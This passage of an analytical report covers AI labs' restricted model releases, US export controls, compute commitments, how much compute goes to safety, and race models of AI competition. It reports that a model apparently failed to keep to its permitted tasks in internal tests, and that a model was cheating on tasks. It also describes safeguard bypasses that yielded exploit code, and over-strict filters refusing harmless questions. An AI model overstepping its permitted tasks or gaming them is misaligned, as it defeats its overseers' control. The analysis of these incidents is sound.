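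A chip shortage explains only part of the policy. A company whose only problem was a lack of chips could sell the model to anyone at a price high enough to limit demand, or cap each customer's use. Anthropic instead chose its partners by the software they look after and gave them the first $100 million of use for free.

### The case that Anthropic feared copying

Stratechery also suggests that Anthropic had a reason to keep Mythos away from distillers. If Chinese developers couldn't train on its answers, their free open models would improve more slowly and Anthropic could charge more for Claude. According to the essay, worse open models would also leave more chips for Anthropic to buy, at lower prices, because the companies running those models would need fewer.

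The restriction probably protected the model from distillation. In September, Anthropic reported that all the distillation campaigns it had found since February targeted publicly available models, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But a restriction meant only to stop hackers would also have kept out anonymous accounts and had the same result, so the lack of attempts is almost no evidence of why Anthropic restricted access.

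Google was one of the launch partners, which counts slightly against this explanation because Google competes directly with Anthropic. But Anthropic may have trusted a known company under contract far more than a network of fake accounts. Better evidence for the explanation would be access terms that limited how many answers a partner could collect or store, or an equally restricted release of a model that was valuable to copy but had no unusual ability to do harm.

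### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a test of motive

The June release is a better test because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and differ mainly in their safeguards. Each token takes about the same amount of compute with either model, so a chip shortage can't explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but limited Mythos 5 to a few partners.

Fear of copying doesn't explain the difference well either. A distiller could still question Fable about ordinary programming, which is much of what customers pay for. The cyber safeguards did make Zhipu give up on copying Fable's hacking skills, but those are a small part of what a competitor would want. OpenAI likewise sold Astra widely but withheld its cyber abilities. Withholding them would do little to save chips or protect the model's most valuable skills from copying.

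Danger is therefore the best explanation for the restrictions that remained from June on. The evidence doesn't settle why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for people who see the company's warnings as marketing, and notes that Anthropic publicly released a version of the model only two months after calling it too dangerous.

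By June, Anthropic had built stronger safeguards. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. It had also cut the price from five times that of Opus to two times, which suggests that the new model was cheaper to run. Anthropic's two conditions for a general release, one stated publicly and the other in the leaked draft, were therefore apparently met at about the same time. Either alone could have caused the delay. Dated internal records could show which one Anthropic was still waiting for in May.

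### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

US export controls caused the suspension. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reports. The ban also applied inside the United States, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees too.

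The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it no longer needed a licence. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives the same dates. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

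The reason for the order is less certain, since the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* examined its legal basis. According to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also traces the order to a report by Amazon's researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

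Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding because every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is correct, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger. However, Anthropic made this comparison itself, and the government has not released its evidence.

The suspension also cut off the defenders Mythos 5 was meant for. Some American organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and foreign partners waited longer. Older models with weaker cyber safeguards, such as Opus 4.8, stayed on sale throughout.

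To get Fable back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Fable's filters were already strict. The day after launch, they switched a writer for Understanding AI to the weaker Opus 4.8 for asking "What is protein?" A developer that can lose its main product over one narrow bypass has a strong commercial reason to block too much.

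Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for such bypasses. It would rate how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might prevent another abrupt shutdown, but companies that sell AI models have an interest in low scores, so the government or an independent body would need to check them.

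### How much time defenders gained

According to Anthropic, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. A flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Before they do, attackers can study a published repair to find the weakness in machines that lack it.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly the repairs proceed. Suppose the partners fix half of the remaining flaws every h weeks. After t weeks, the share they have fixed is

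1 − 2^(−t/h).

If h is eight weeks, they fix 23 per cent in the three weeks between the Glasswing announcement and the institute's results for GPT-5.5. They fix 86 per cent in the 23 weeks before the US government's mid-September assessment of GLM-5.3, the downloadable model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at exploiting Chrome. The repair rate is invented, but the comparison shows how much the share fixed depends on which competing model is taken to end the head start. A criminal would have to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards, while anyone could download GLM-5.3 and remove its refusals, so the longer period is probably closer to the useful head start.

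Restricting access also reduces the number of accounts that a criminal could steal or rent, but an unauthorised group still gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. Such a breach is more likely with 200 organisations, many of them with large staffs, than with 50. Anthropic's security requirements for partners therefore matter as much as the number of partners.

### What outsiders lose

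A limited release means fewer people can check the developer's claims. The AI Security Institute could test Mythos Preview, but academics needed an invitation. Columnists and customers had only a few users' reports from which to judge whether the model was really too dangerous to sell.

The Amazon case suggests that invited testers miss ways around a model's safeguards. Governments, private companies and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, yet Amazon's report of a bypass reached the White House within three days of the launch. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so the case doesn't prove that a wider public would have found the bypass first. Anthropic now invites security researchers to submit bypasses through the reporting service HackerOne, and it has promised the US government earlier access to models and safeguards. Independent academics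 gain much less from the government's earlier access than from being able to submit bypasses.

The chosen customers gain a commercial advantage too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and for months they could use a tool that smaller competitors couldn't buy. Starting with large companies makes sense because they make much of the software that most people depend on. But a small hospital that uses less common programs may be just as exposed and have nobody looking for flaws in them. The programme Anthropic opened in October is fairer because qualified security professionals can apply, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

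The developer has the earliest and fullest access. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for several weeks before telling the public what the model could do, and the model continued to change afterwards. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version, which also became the first model to solve a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, that the earlier version had failed to complete. Anthropic had not released the newer version under a new name, so without the institute's second test few people outside the company would have known about the improvement.

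Vetting customers also does not prevent harm that a model causes without a malicious user. The people most exposed to this harm at first are the developer's own staff and the trusted testers who work with fewer filters. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its permitted tasks in internal tests. This protected customers but not necessarily the company's own systems.

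## Paying for compute, and how much of it goes to safety work

A developer that shelves a model, or sells it only to approved customers, still has to pay most of its chip costs. This gives it a reason to release models early and to use its chips for work that earns money instead of for safety research.

### How a chip order becomes pressure to release

Large data centres take years to build and connect to power, so a developer orders capacity long before it knows what its models will earn. In autumn 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI's annualised revenue, the current rate of sales extended over a year, was then a little over $20 billion.

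Ordering too little compute is also expensive. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company's explanation, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, was that it had spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, and had booked a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme. After such a quarter, a developer will want to book more capacity in advance, and will then need the sales to pay for it.

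Suppliers help finance the chips, and some tie the terms to growth. In October 2025, the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, in stages, as OpenAI installed up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips. Anthropic may pay some of its lease bills by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes at 9 per cent interest, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a report by Fortune. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.68 billion a year. Delaying a release for safety reasons could trigger the increase if Anthropic lost enough sales as a result.

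Sales in turn depend on new models. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35 per cent in about half a quarter, to over $40 billion, after it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026. These figures come from unnamed sources in a Financial Times report, which Willison (2026) summarises. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 per cent from the first quarter to the second but only 47 per cent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several new Claude Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

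However, the strongest model doesn't always earn the most. Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, reports that 28 per cent of its customers' July spending on Anthropic's models went to Claude Opus 4.8 and only 8 per cent to the more capable but more expensive Fable 5. These figures cover one month and one card company's customers, but they suggest that a developer can hold back its most dangerous model for a while and lose less revenue than the race for the top score would imply, as long as it keeps improving its cheaper models.

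Managers also have to divide the chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to serving customers. Most of the research money paid for experiments rather than the final training of released models. A safety team that wants more chips has to take them from serving customers, training the next model or running experiments for later models.

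### OpenAI's plans to 2030

OpenAI's compute and revenue have grown almost in step. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, published these figures in January 2026.

| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

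The last column is calculated by division. Friar argued that more compute had led to better products and more revenue. The figures fit her argument, but they would look much the same if customer demand had grown first and OpenAI had bought compute to keep up. Either way, three years of this pattern give OpenAI a strong reason to keep buying compute.

OpenAI's spending plans for the rest of the decade are known mainly from press reports. CNBC reported in February 2026, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI had told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030 and expected revenue of more than $280 billion that year. Later reports put the spending at about $750 billion and then, in September, at $856 billion. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, $856 billion would be $171 billion a year, more than four times the annualised revenue that the Financial Times reported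 in August.

Investors and lenders have to cover the difference until sales catch up. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. That projection predates the compute plans above, so the figures shouldn't be combined in one calculation, but both imply that OpenAI will need outside funding. To raise it, OpenAI needs investors to believe in years of rapid growth, and a long delay to a flagship model would make them harder to convince.

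OpenAI is a private company, so it doesn't have to publish its accounts, and reporters usually see the figures someone has chosen to give them. Investors might learn more if it sold shares to the public, but Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027.

### Anthropic's contracts

According to its prospectus, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and another $17.0 billion from July to September. The quarterly figures are unaudited. Most of its reported $104 billion net loss over the nine months is an accounting entry for the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, not money Anthropic spent.

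By 10 November, Anthropic had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's sales come to about $68 billion a year, so the $70.7 billion would use up all of its revenue for a year.

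The bills then get larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030. If that includes the $70.7 billion, about $381 billion falls in the 39 months from October 2027, an average of $117 billion a year. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned about $2 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. To keep that ratio, it would need revenue of roughly $240 billion a year, three and a half times its third-quarter pace.

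Reuters used an earlier confidential draft and counted at least $518 billion in commitments over a decade, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic would have to pay even if it didn't use the capacity. MarketWatch's total from the October filing was as much as $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that these estimates include different kinds of contract, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the commitments grew.

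One of Anthropic's compute suppliers, SpaceX, is also a direct competitor that develops the Grok models. In May, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus an agreement under which Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at its Colossus and Colossus 2 data centres. Willison (2026) quotes the disclosure, which also states that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. By October, the two companies had expanded the agreement to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

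Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic and sell AI models of their own. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that such providers could favour their own products when they allocate capacity. To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun to lease data-centre capacity directly, under five-year leases with payments of $125.2 billion. The leases make it harder for a rival to cut off Anthropic's compute, but they add to what it must pay even in a bad year. Anthropic acknowledges that its costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use, and that slow growth could leave it short of cash or even in default.

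Anthropic is not short of cash yet. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay these bills for about 20 months with no revenue. A delay of a few weeks would not endanger the company, so commitments of this size don't by themselves force it to release a model before the model is ready.

Shareholders' expectations may matter more. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed. That valued the company at over $1 trillion, or about 16 times its annualized third-quarter sales, which makes sense only if sales keep growing quickly. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell 801 million shares. At $83 each, they would raise about $66.5 billion before fees, less than one year of its compute obligations.

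### Electricity

Chips earn nothing without electricity, but their owner still has to pay for them. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. At that power, it would use 8.3 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as 790,000 average American homes. The electricity would cost about $500 million a year at an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Anthropic will pay SpaceX six times that annual cost every month to rent computing capacity. The contract covers more than this one site, so the comparison is inexact, but it shows why a developer will pay a high price for electricity to get its chips running a few months sooner.

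The company building Colossus 2 installed gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, rather than wait for the grid to supply all its power. The company benefits from starting sooner, but the turbines expose people living nearby to exhaust. Civil rights and environmental groups had already accused it of running turbines at the first Colossus site without the necessary air-quality permits.

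Grid operators and regulators can delay data centres' connections to the grid. In June 2026, the federal energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Texas, which runs most of its grid outside federal control, paused grid approvals in August. Anthropic told investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay its connections.

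Unlike one company's decision to slow down, a limit of this kind holds back every developer waiting for a connection in the same place, so none of them falls behind the others in the queue. But it favours companies whose data centres already have power, and it makes each working chip more valuable. A safety team may then find it harder to get chips, because the company could earn more by using them for something else.

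Developers have offered to pay some of the costs that would otherwise fall on the public. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and, where it can't add new generation, to cover any rise in electricity prices it causes. According to IBTimes UK, the company was still working out what to do about the capacity it leases in existing data centres, which provides much of its compute.

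### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's prospectus describes safety as both a cost and a protection for the business. Anthropic said that pauses in training could delay revenue, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also warned that its directors' duty to consider the public could conflict with its financial performance and lower the value of its shares, EconoTimes reports. These warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim they weren't told of the risk if they lose money because Anthropic waited to secure its weights.

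Poor safety would cost investors money too. Anthropic said a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives shareholders a financial reason to want caution, but a limited one, because much of the damage would fall on other companies.

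Anthropic also acknowledged that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In the November amendment, it added that it might "imminently" reach the point at which its safety policy recognises "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That is an unusual thing to tell investors, and it could either worry them or persuade them that the company is about to pull ahead.

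Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic is in its prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it looks like a normal company. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Lawyers write risk factors mainly to protect a company from lawsuits, so neither the warnings nor the reassurances are very good evidence of what its managers will do when a delay becomes expensive.

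Their treatment of safeguards offers some evidence. On 1 September, eight weeks before it published the prospectus, Anthropic released versions of Fable and Mythos that interrupted customers less. It said that safeguards would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60 per cent less often on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work.

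A filter can intervene less often without protecting less. Suppose a filter intervenes on 1,000 requests a day, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 harmless. A better filter could cut the total by 85 per cent, to 150, and still catch all 50 dangerous requests, but a looser one could reach the same total while missing half of them. Anthropic's percentages fit both cases, so an outsider can't tell which applies without knowing how many dangerous requests the old and new filters each let through.

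### What two weeks without training costs

The chips that a developer uses for training cost money even when training stops. Let B be the yearly compute bill, s the share of it that pays for training, and d the number of days without training. The bill for the unused chips is

B × s × d / 365.

The developer can recover some of this by letting the chips serve customers. If it can switch a share u of them, and each dollar of chip time spent on customers brings in r dollars of extra revenue, the net cost is

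B × s × (d / 365) × (1 − u × r).

A hypothetical developer spends $36.5 billion a year on compute, or $100 million a day, and uses 40 per cent of that compute for training. If it did no training for two weeks, $560 million of chip time would go unused.

| What the training chips do for two weeks | Extra revenue | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| All stand idle | $0 | $560 million lost |
| Half serve customers, at $1 per dollar of chip time | $280 million | $280 million lost |
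| Half serve customers, at $2 per dollar | $560 million | No loss |
| All serve customers, at $2 per dollar | $1.12 billion | $560 million gained |

A pause can therefore pay for itself in the short run if customers are waiting for capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on serving customers, so $2 of revenue per dollar of chip time is a reasonable assumption for a company that is turning customers away. But that ratio is an average, and extra capacity brings in much less once demand is met. Switching also takes some engineering, though Anthropic's software for distributing work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD should make it easier.

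The same calculation with Anthropic's actual obligations of $70.7 billion puts two weeks of all its compute at $2.7 billion. In the first half of 2026, training, research and the company's own use of Claude made up about two-thirds of its compute spending. If that share still held, stopping all of this work for two weeks would leave about $1.8 billion of chip time to fill. A real pause would usually leave less, because researchers can continue other work. When Anthropic postponed its next large training run in November, smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

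The table leaves out the sales a developer loses when its next model is late. Suppose the model would add $150 million a week in profit while it stayed ahead, and a rival would overtake it on a fixed date seven weeks after its planned release. A two-week delay would cost $300 million. If the rival also slowed down by two weeks, the developer would still lead for seven weeks and would lose little by earning the profit later. For a company with plenty of customers, the cost of a pause may therefore depend more on what its competitors do than on the price of idle chips.

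### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over those four years.

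The share was large because the team planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, and then use vast amounts of compute to run it at scale.

OpenAI didn't explain how it would count the 20 per cent. It might have meant a fifth of its 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or one year's use of that fifth spread over all four. Friar's figures show how much these two readings differ. The table counts only the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2023 as what it had "secured" when it made the promise. If it had also signed contracts for chips that hadn't arrived, the figures in the first two rows would be higher.

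| Reading of the promise | Compute owed in 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's compute at the 2023 level, spread over four years | 0.01 gigawatts | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the 2023 level in every year | 0.04 gigawatts | 2% |
| A fifth of all compute in every year | 0.38 gigawatts | 20% |

The promise would have been worth much less than it sounded even if OpenAI had kept it under either of the first two readings. If a company triples its compute each year, a fifth of today's amount will be only a small share of its total in two years.

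Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI hadn't kept its promise to give the safety team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023. About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team said that it had never received anything close to that share, and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. They also said that nobody had settled how to measure the 20 per cent, so the exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. This doesn't excuse the refusals, because the team was far below the promised amount under the interpretations they described.

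Leike had given part of this account under his own name a few days earlier, just after he and Sutskever resigned. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute, but he didn't say what percentage of compute it received. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members into other research groups, and Leike joined Anthropic.

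OpenAI had little compute to spare during the team's short existence. In November 2023, it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to the $20-a-month version of ChatGPT because it couldn't serve them all. To give the safety team its chips, OpenAI would have had to turn away more subscribers or slow work on the next model.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Neither this reply nor a longer one he wrote with Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave a figure for the team's compute. Five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise, and in July 2024 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that the promise had always been meant to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this publicly the next day.

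Kwon's explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts count towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI could meet its promise partly with work it was already doing and needed to do anyway to sell ChatGPT.

### Counting safety's share

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what share of its compute has gone to safety since then, so outsiders have only proposals and a few partial figures. In *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 colleagues called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The proposal covered research spending in general, not only chips.

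Anthropic reported that classifiers it tested in early 2025 to block help with dangerous weapons added 23.7 per cent to the compute cost of running the model. A year later, it had a version that added about 1 per cent. If these percentages applied to all of the $2.38 billion Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, the older system would have cost about $564 million and the newer one about $24 million. Commercial interest helped safety here, because a developer has a strong reason to make its safeguards cheaper and is more likely to keep a cheap one switched on.

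The share of compute that goes to safety can also fall because safety measures have become more efficient. A developer that replaced the older classifiers with the newer ones would report using much less compute for safety, but might protect the public just as well.

Any single percentage would depend heavily on what counts as safety work. Suppose a developer uses 2 per cent of its compute for research on controlling future systems, 3 per cent for testing models before release, 4 per cent for filters and monitoring, and 6 per cent for training that makes its models both more helpful and less likely to help criminals. Its safety share could be anywhere from 2 per cent, counting only the first category, to 15 per cent, counting all four. The lower figure leaves out work that protects people today, and the higher one includes work the company would do anyway because customers want a model that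 behaves well.

Separate figures for each category would avoid much of this. Companies that rent out chips already record who uses them and for how long, and developers closely track the use of their own clusters because they are expensive. An auditor could check those records without seeing the content of the research. Such an audit could also have settled whether OpenAI kept its promise.

Staff numbers are easier to publish than compute figures but less informative. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic said in November 2026 it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. That is about 2 per cent of the roughly 5,300 people it employed in September. Without chips to run their experiments, the reassigned employees could end up in the same position as the Superalignment team.

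### Safety research that runs on chips

Safety researchers once needed little compute compared with the people who trained the models. That could change if AI systems do more of the research, as the Superalignment team had planned. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper from August 2026, is part of this work. An alignment failure is unintended behaviour by a model, such as cheating on a task. An automated researcher can propose a change to a model's training, train a copy with that change, and test whether the bad behaviour has gone and whether the model has lost other abilities. It can repeat this process day and night, and each attempt uses compute.

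The number of chips safety work needs depends mostly on the size of the models it works on. Suppose 100 automated researchers each run ten experiments a day, and each experiment uses eight chips for three hours. That is 24,000 chip-hours a day. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the experiments would cost $72,000 a day, or about $26 million a year, which is less than a thousandth of the hypothetical $36.5 billion compute bill above. Inference for the researchers themselves would add to this.

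If each experiment instead took 1,000 chips for a day, because the researchers had to work on a model near the frontier, it would cost $72,000. Running a thousand of them a day would cost about $26 billion a year and take up most of the developer's compute. No company would agree to that, so the researchers would have to try most ideas on small models and choose a few for the large one. This works only if remedies that succeed on small models also succeed on large ones. When they don't, a safety team with a small budget could produce many promising results and be unable to find out which hold for the model that customers use.

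Automated research also makes it harder to tell safety work from other work. The agents that repair a model's bad behaviour could use much the same skills and equipment to make it more capable, and a developer under pressure to grow has a strong reason to assign them to that instead. It could count the agents' early development as safety spending and later use them mostly to build its next model. OpenAI's managers faced the same decision in 2023, over far fewer chips.

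## Safety pledges that depend on the lead over rivals

A safety team needs time as well as chips, and a developer with a rival close behind has less time to give it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all acknowledge this in their safety policies, which let them do less on safety if their competitors do less. Theorists had described the problem years earlier.

### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

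c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 (whoever causes it), and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

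When every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends on the gap between the best two, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it accepts second place, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader would lose the race if it chose a safety level above Δ/e, so it chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead, Δ, is larger than e. The table shows the result for two teams.

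| Lead Δ | Leader's safety if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety if e = 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Copying shortens the lead. When a leader is 0.4 ahead and e is 0.5, its safety level is 0.8. If the follower halves the gap by distilling the leader's model, the leader cuts its safety to 0.4 and the chance of disaster triples. If the follower steals the weights and gets within 0.1, the chance of disaster reaches 80 per cent. This would happen even if the copy kept all the original's safeguards, because the leader is the one that becomes less careful. Developers therefore have a safety argument against distillation that doesn't depend on how the copier behaves.

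Halving the gap also lowers the follower's payoff, from 0.4 to 0.2, because the follower shares in any disaster. It would gain only by passing the leader and getting more than 0.2 ahead. Real distillers have other reasons to copy, since they can sell the resulting model long before anyone wins a race and would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster.

The teams in this model cannot copy each other, so applying it to theft and distillation is an inference. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 only partly fits that inference. In the months after the largest known distillation campaign against it, the company delayed a training run to protect its weights better, so the threat of copying led it to put more effort into one kind of safety.

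### More teams, more hostility and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does. When µ is close to zero, skipping precautions is almost the only way to win, so every team skips all of them. The next table shows the results of their formulas for µ = 1.

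| Teams | Hostility e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility between teams raises the chance of disaster in every column. Adding teams also raises it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

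Surprisingly, the safest case is the one in which teams know nothing about anyone's capability. They can't tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome, so they cut fewer. Frontier developers are closer to the last column, since benchmarks and public releases tell them roughly where their rivals stand. Secrecy might therefore make them more careful, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that it also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. Outsiders also can't check the safety of a model they know nothing about.

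### Luck and frustrated followers

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, team 1 beats team 2 with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. Two equal teams each have a 50 per cent chance. If one of them gives up 0.2 of safety, its chance rises to 55 per cent when m is 1 and to 88 per cent when m is 10. Cutting corners gains a team little in the first case and a lot in the second, and the researchers find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They expect m to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as most frontier models are.

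They also qualify the finding about information. Two teams that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut precautions, or that they are close and cut them. The first effect is stronger unless m is high, so public information usually makes a race safer than private information does. They find that a race is more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too, because no team's precautions protect it from the others. This case is closer to reality, since a developer in second place still releases its models.

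A close race can even be the safer one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe let each side decide whether to use a technology now or wait until it understands the risks better. A simplified version of their reasoning starts with a follower that will certainly lose if it waits, which costs it e. If it acts now, it wins with probability p, causes a disaster that costs it 1 with probability d, and otherwise loses anyway. Acting now is the better choice when

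e > d / (p + d).

If gambling carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a follower with a 1 per cent chance of winning would gamble only if e, which measures how much it hates to lose, were above 0.91. A follower with a 40 per cent chance would gamble at any e above 0.2. Followers with little chance of winning therefore give up, while capable ones that hate to lose take the risk. A capable follower that catches up can get the same performance from a version it understands better, which lowers the danger.

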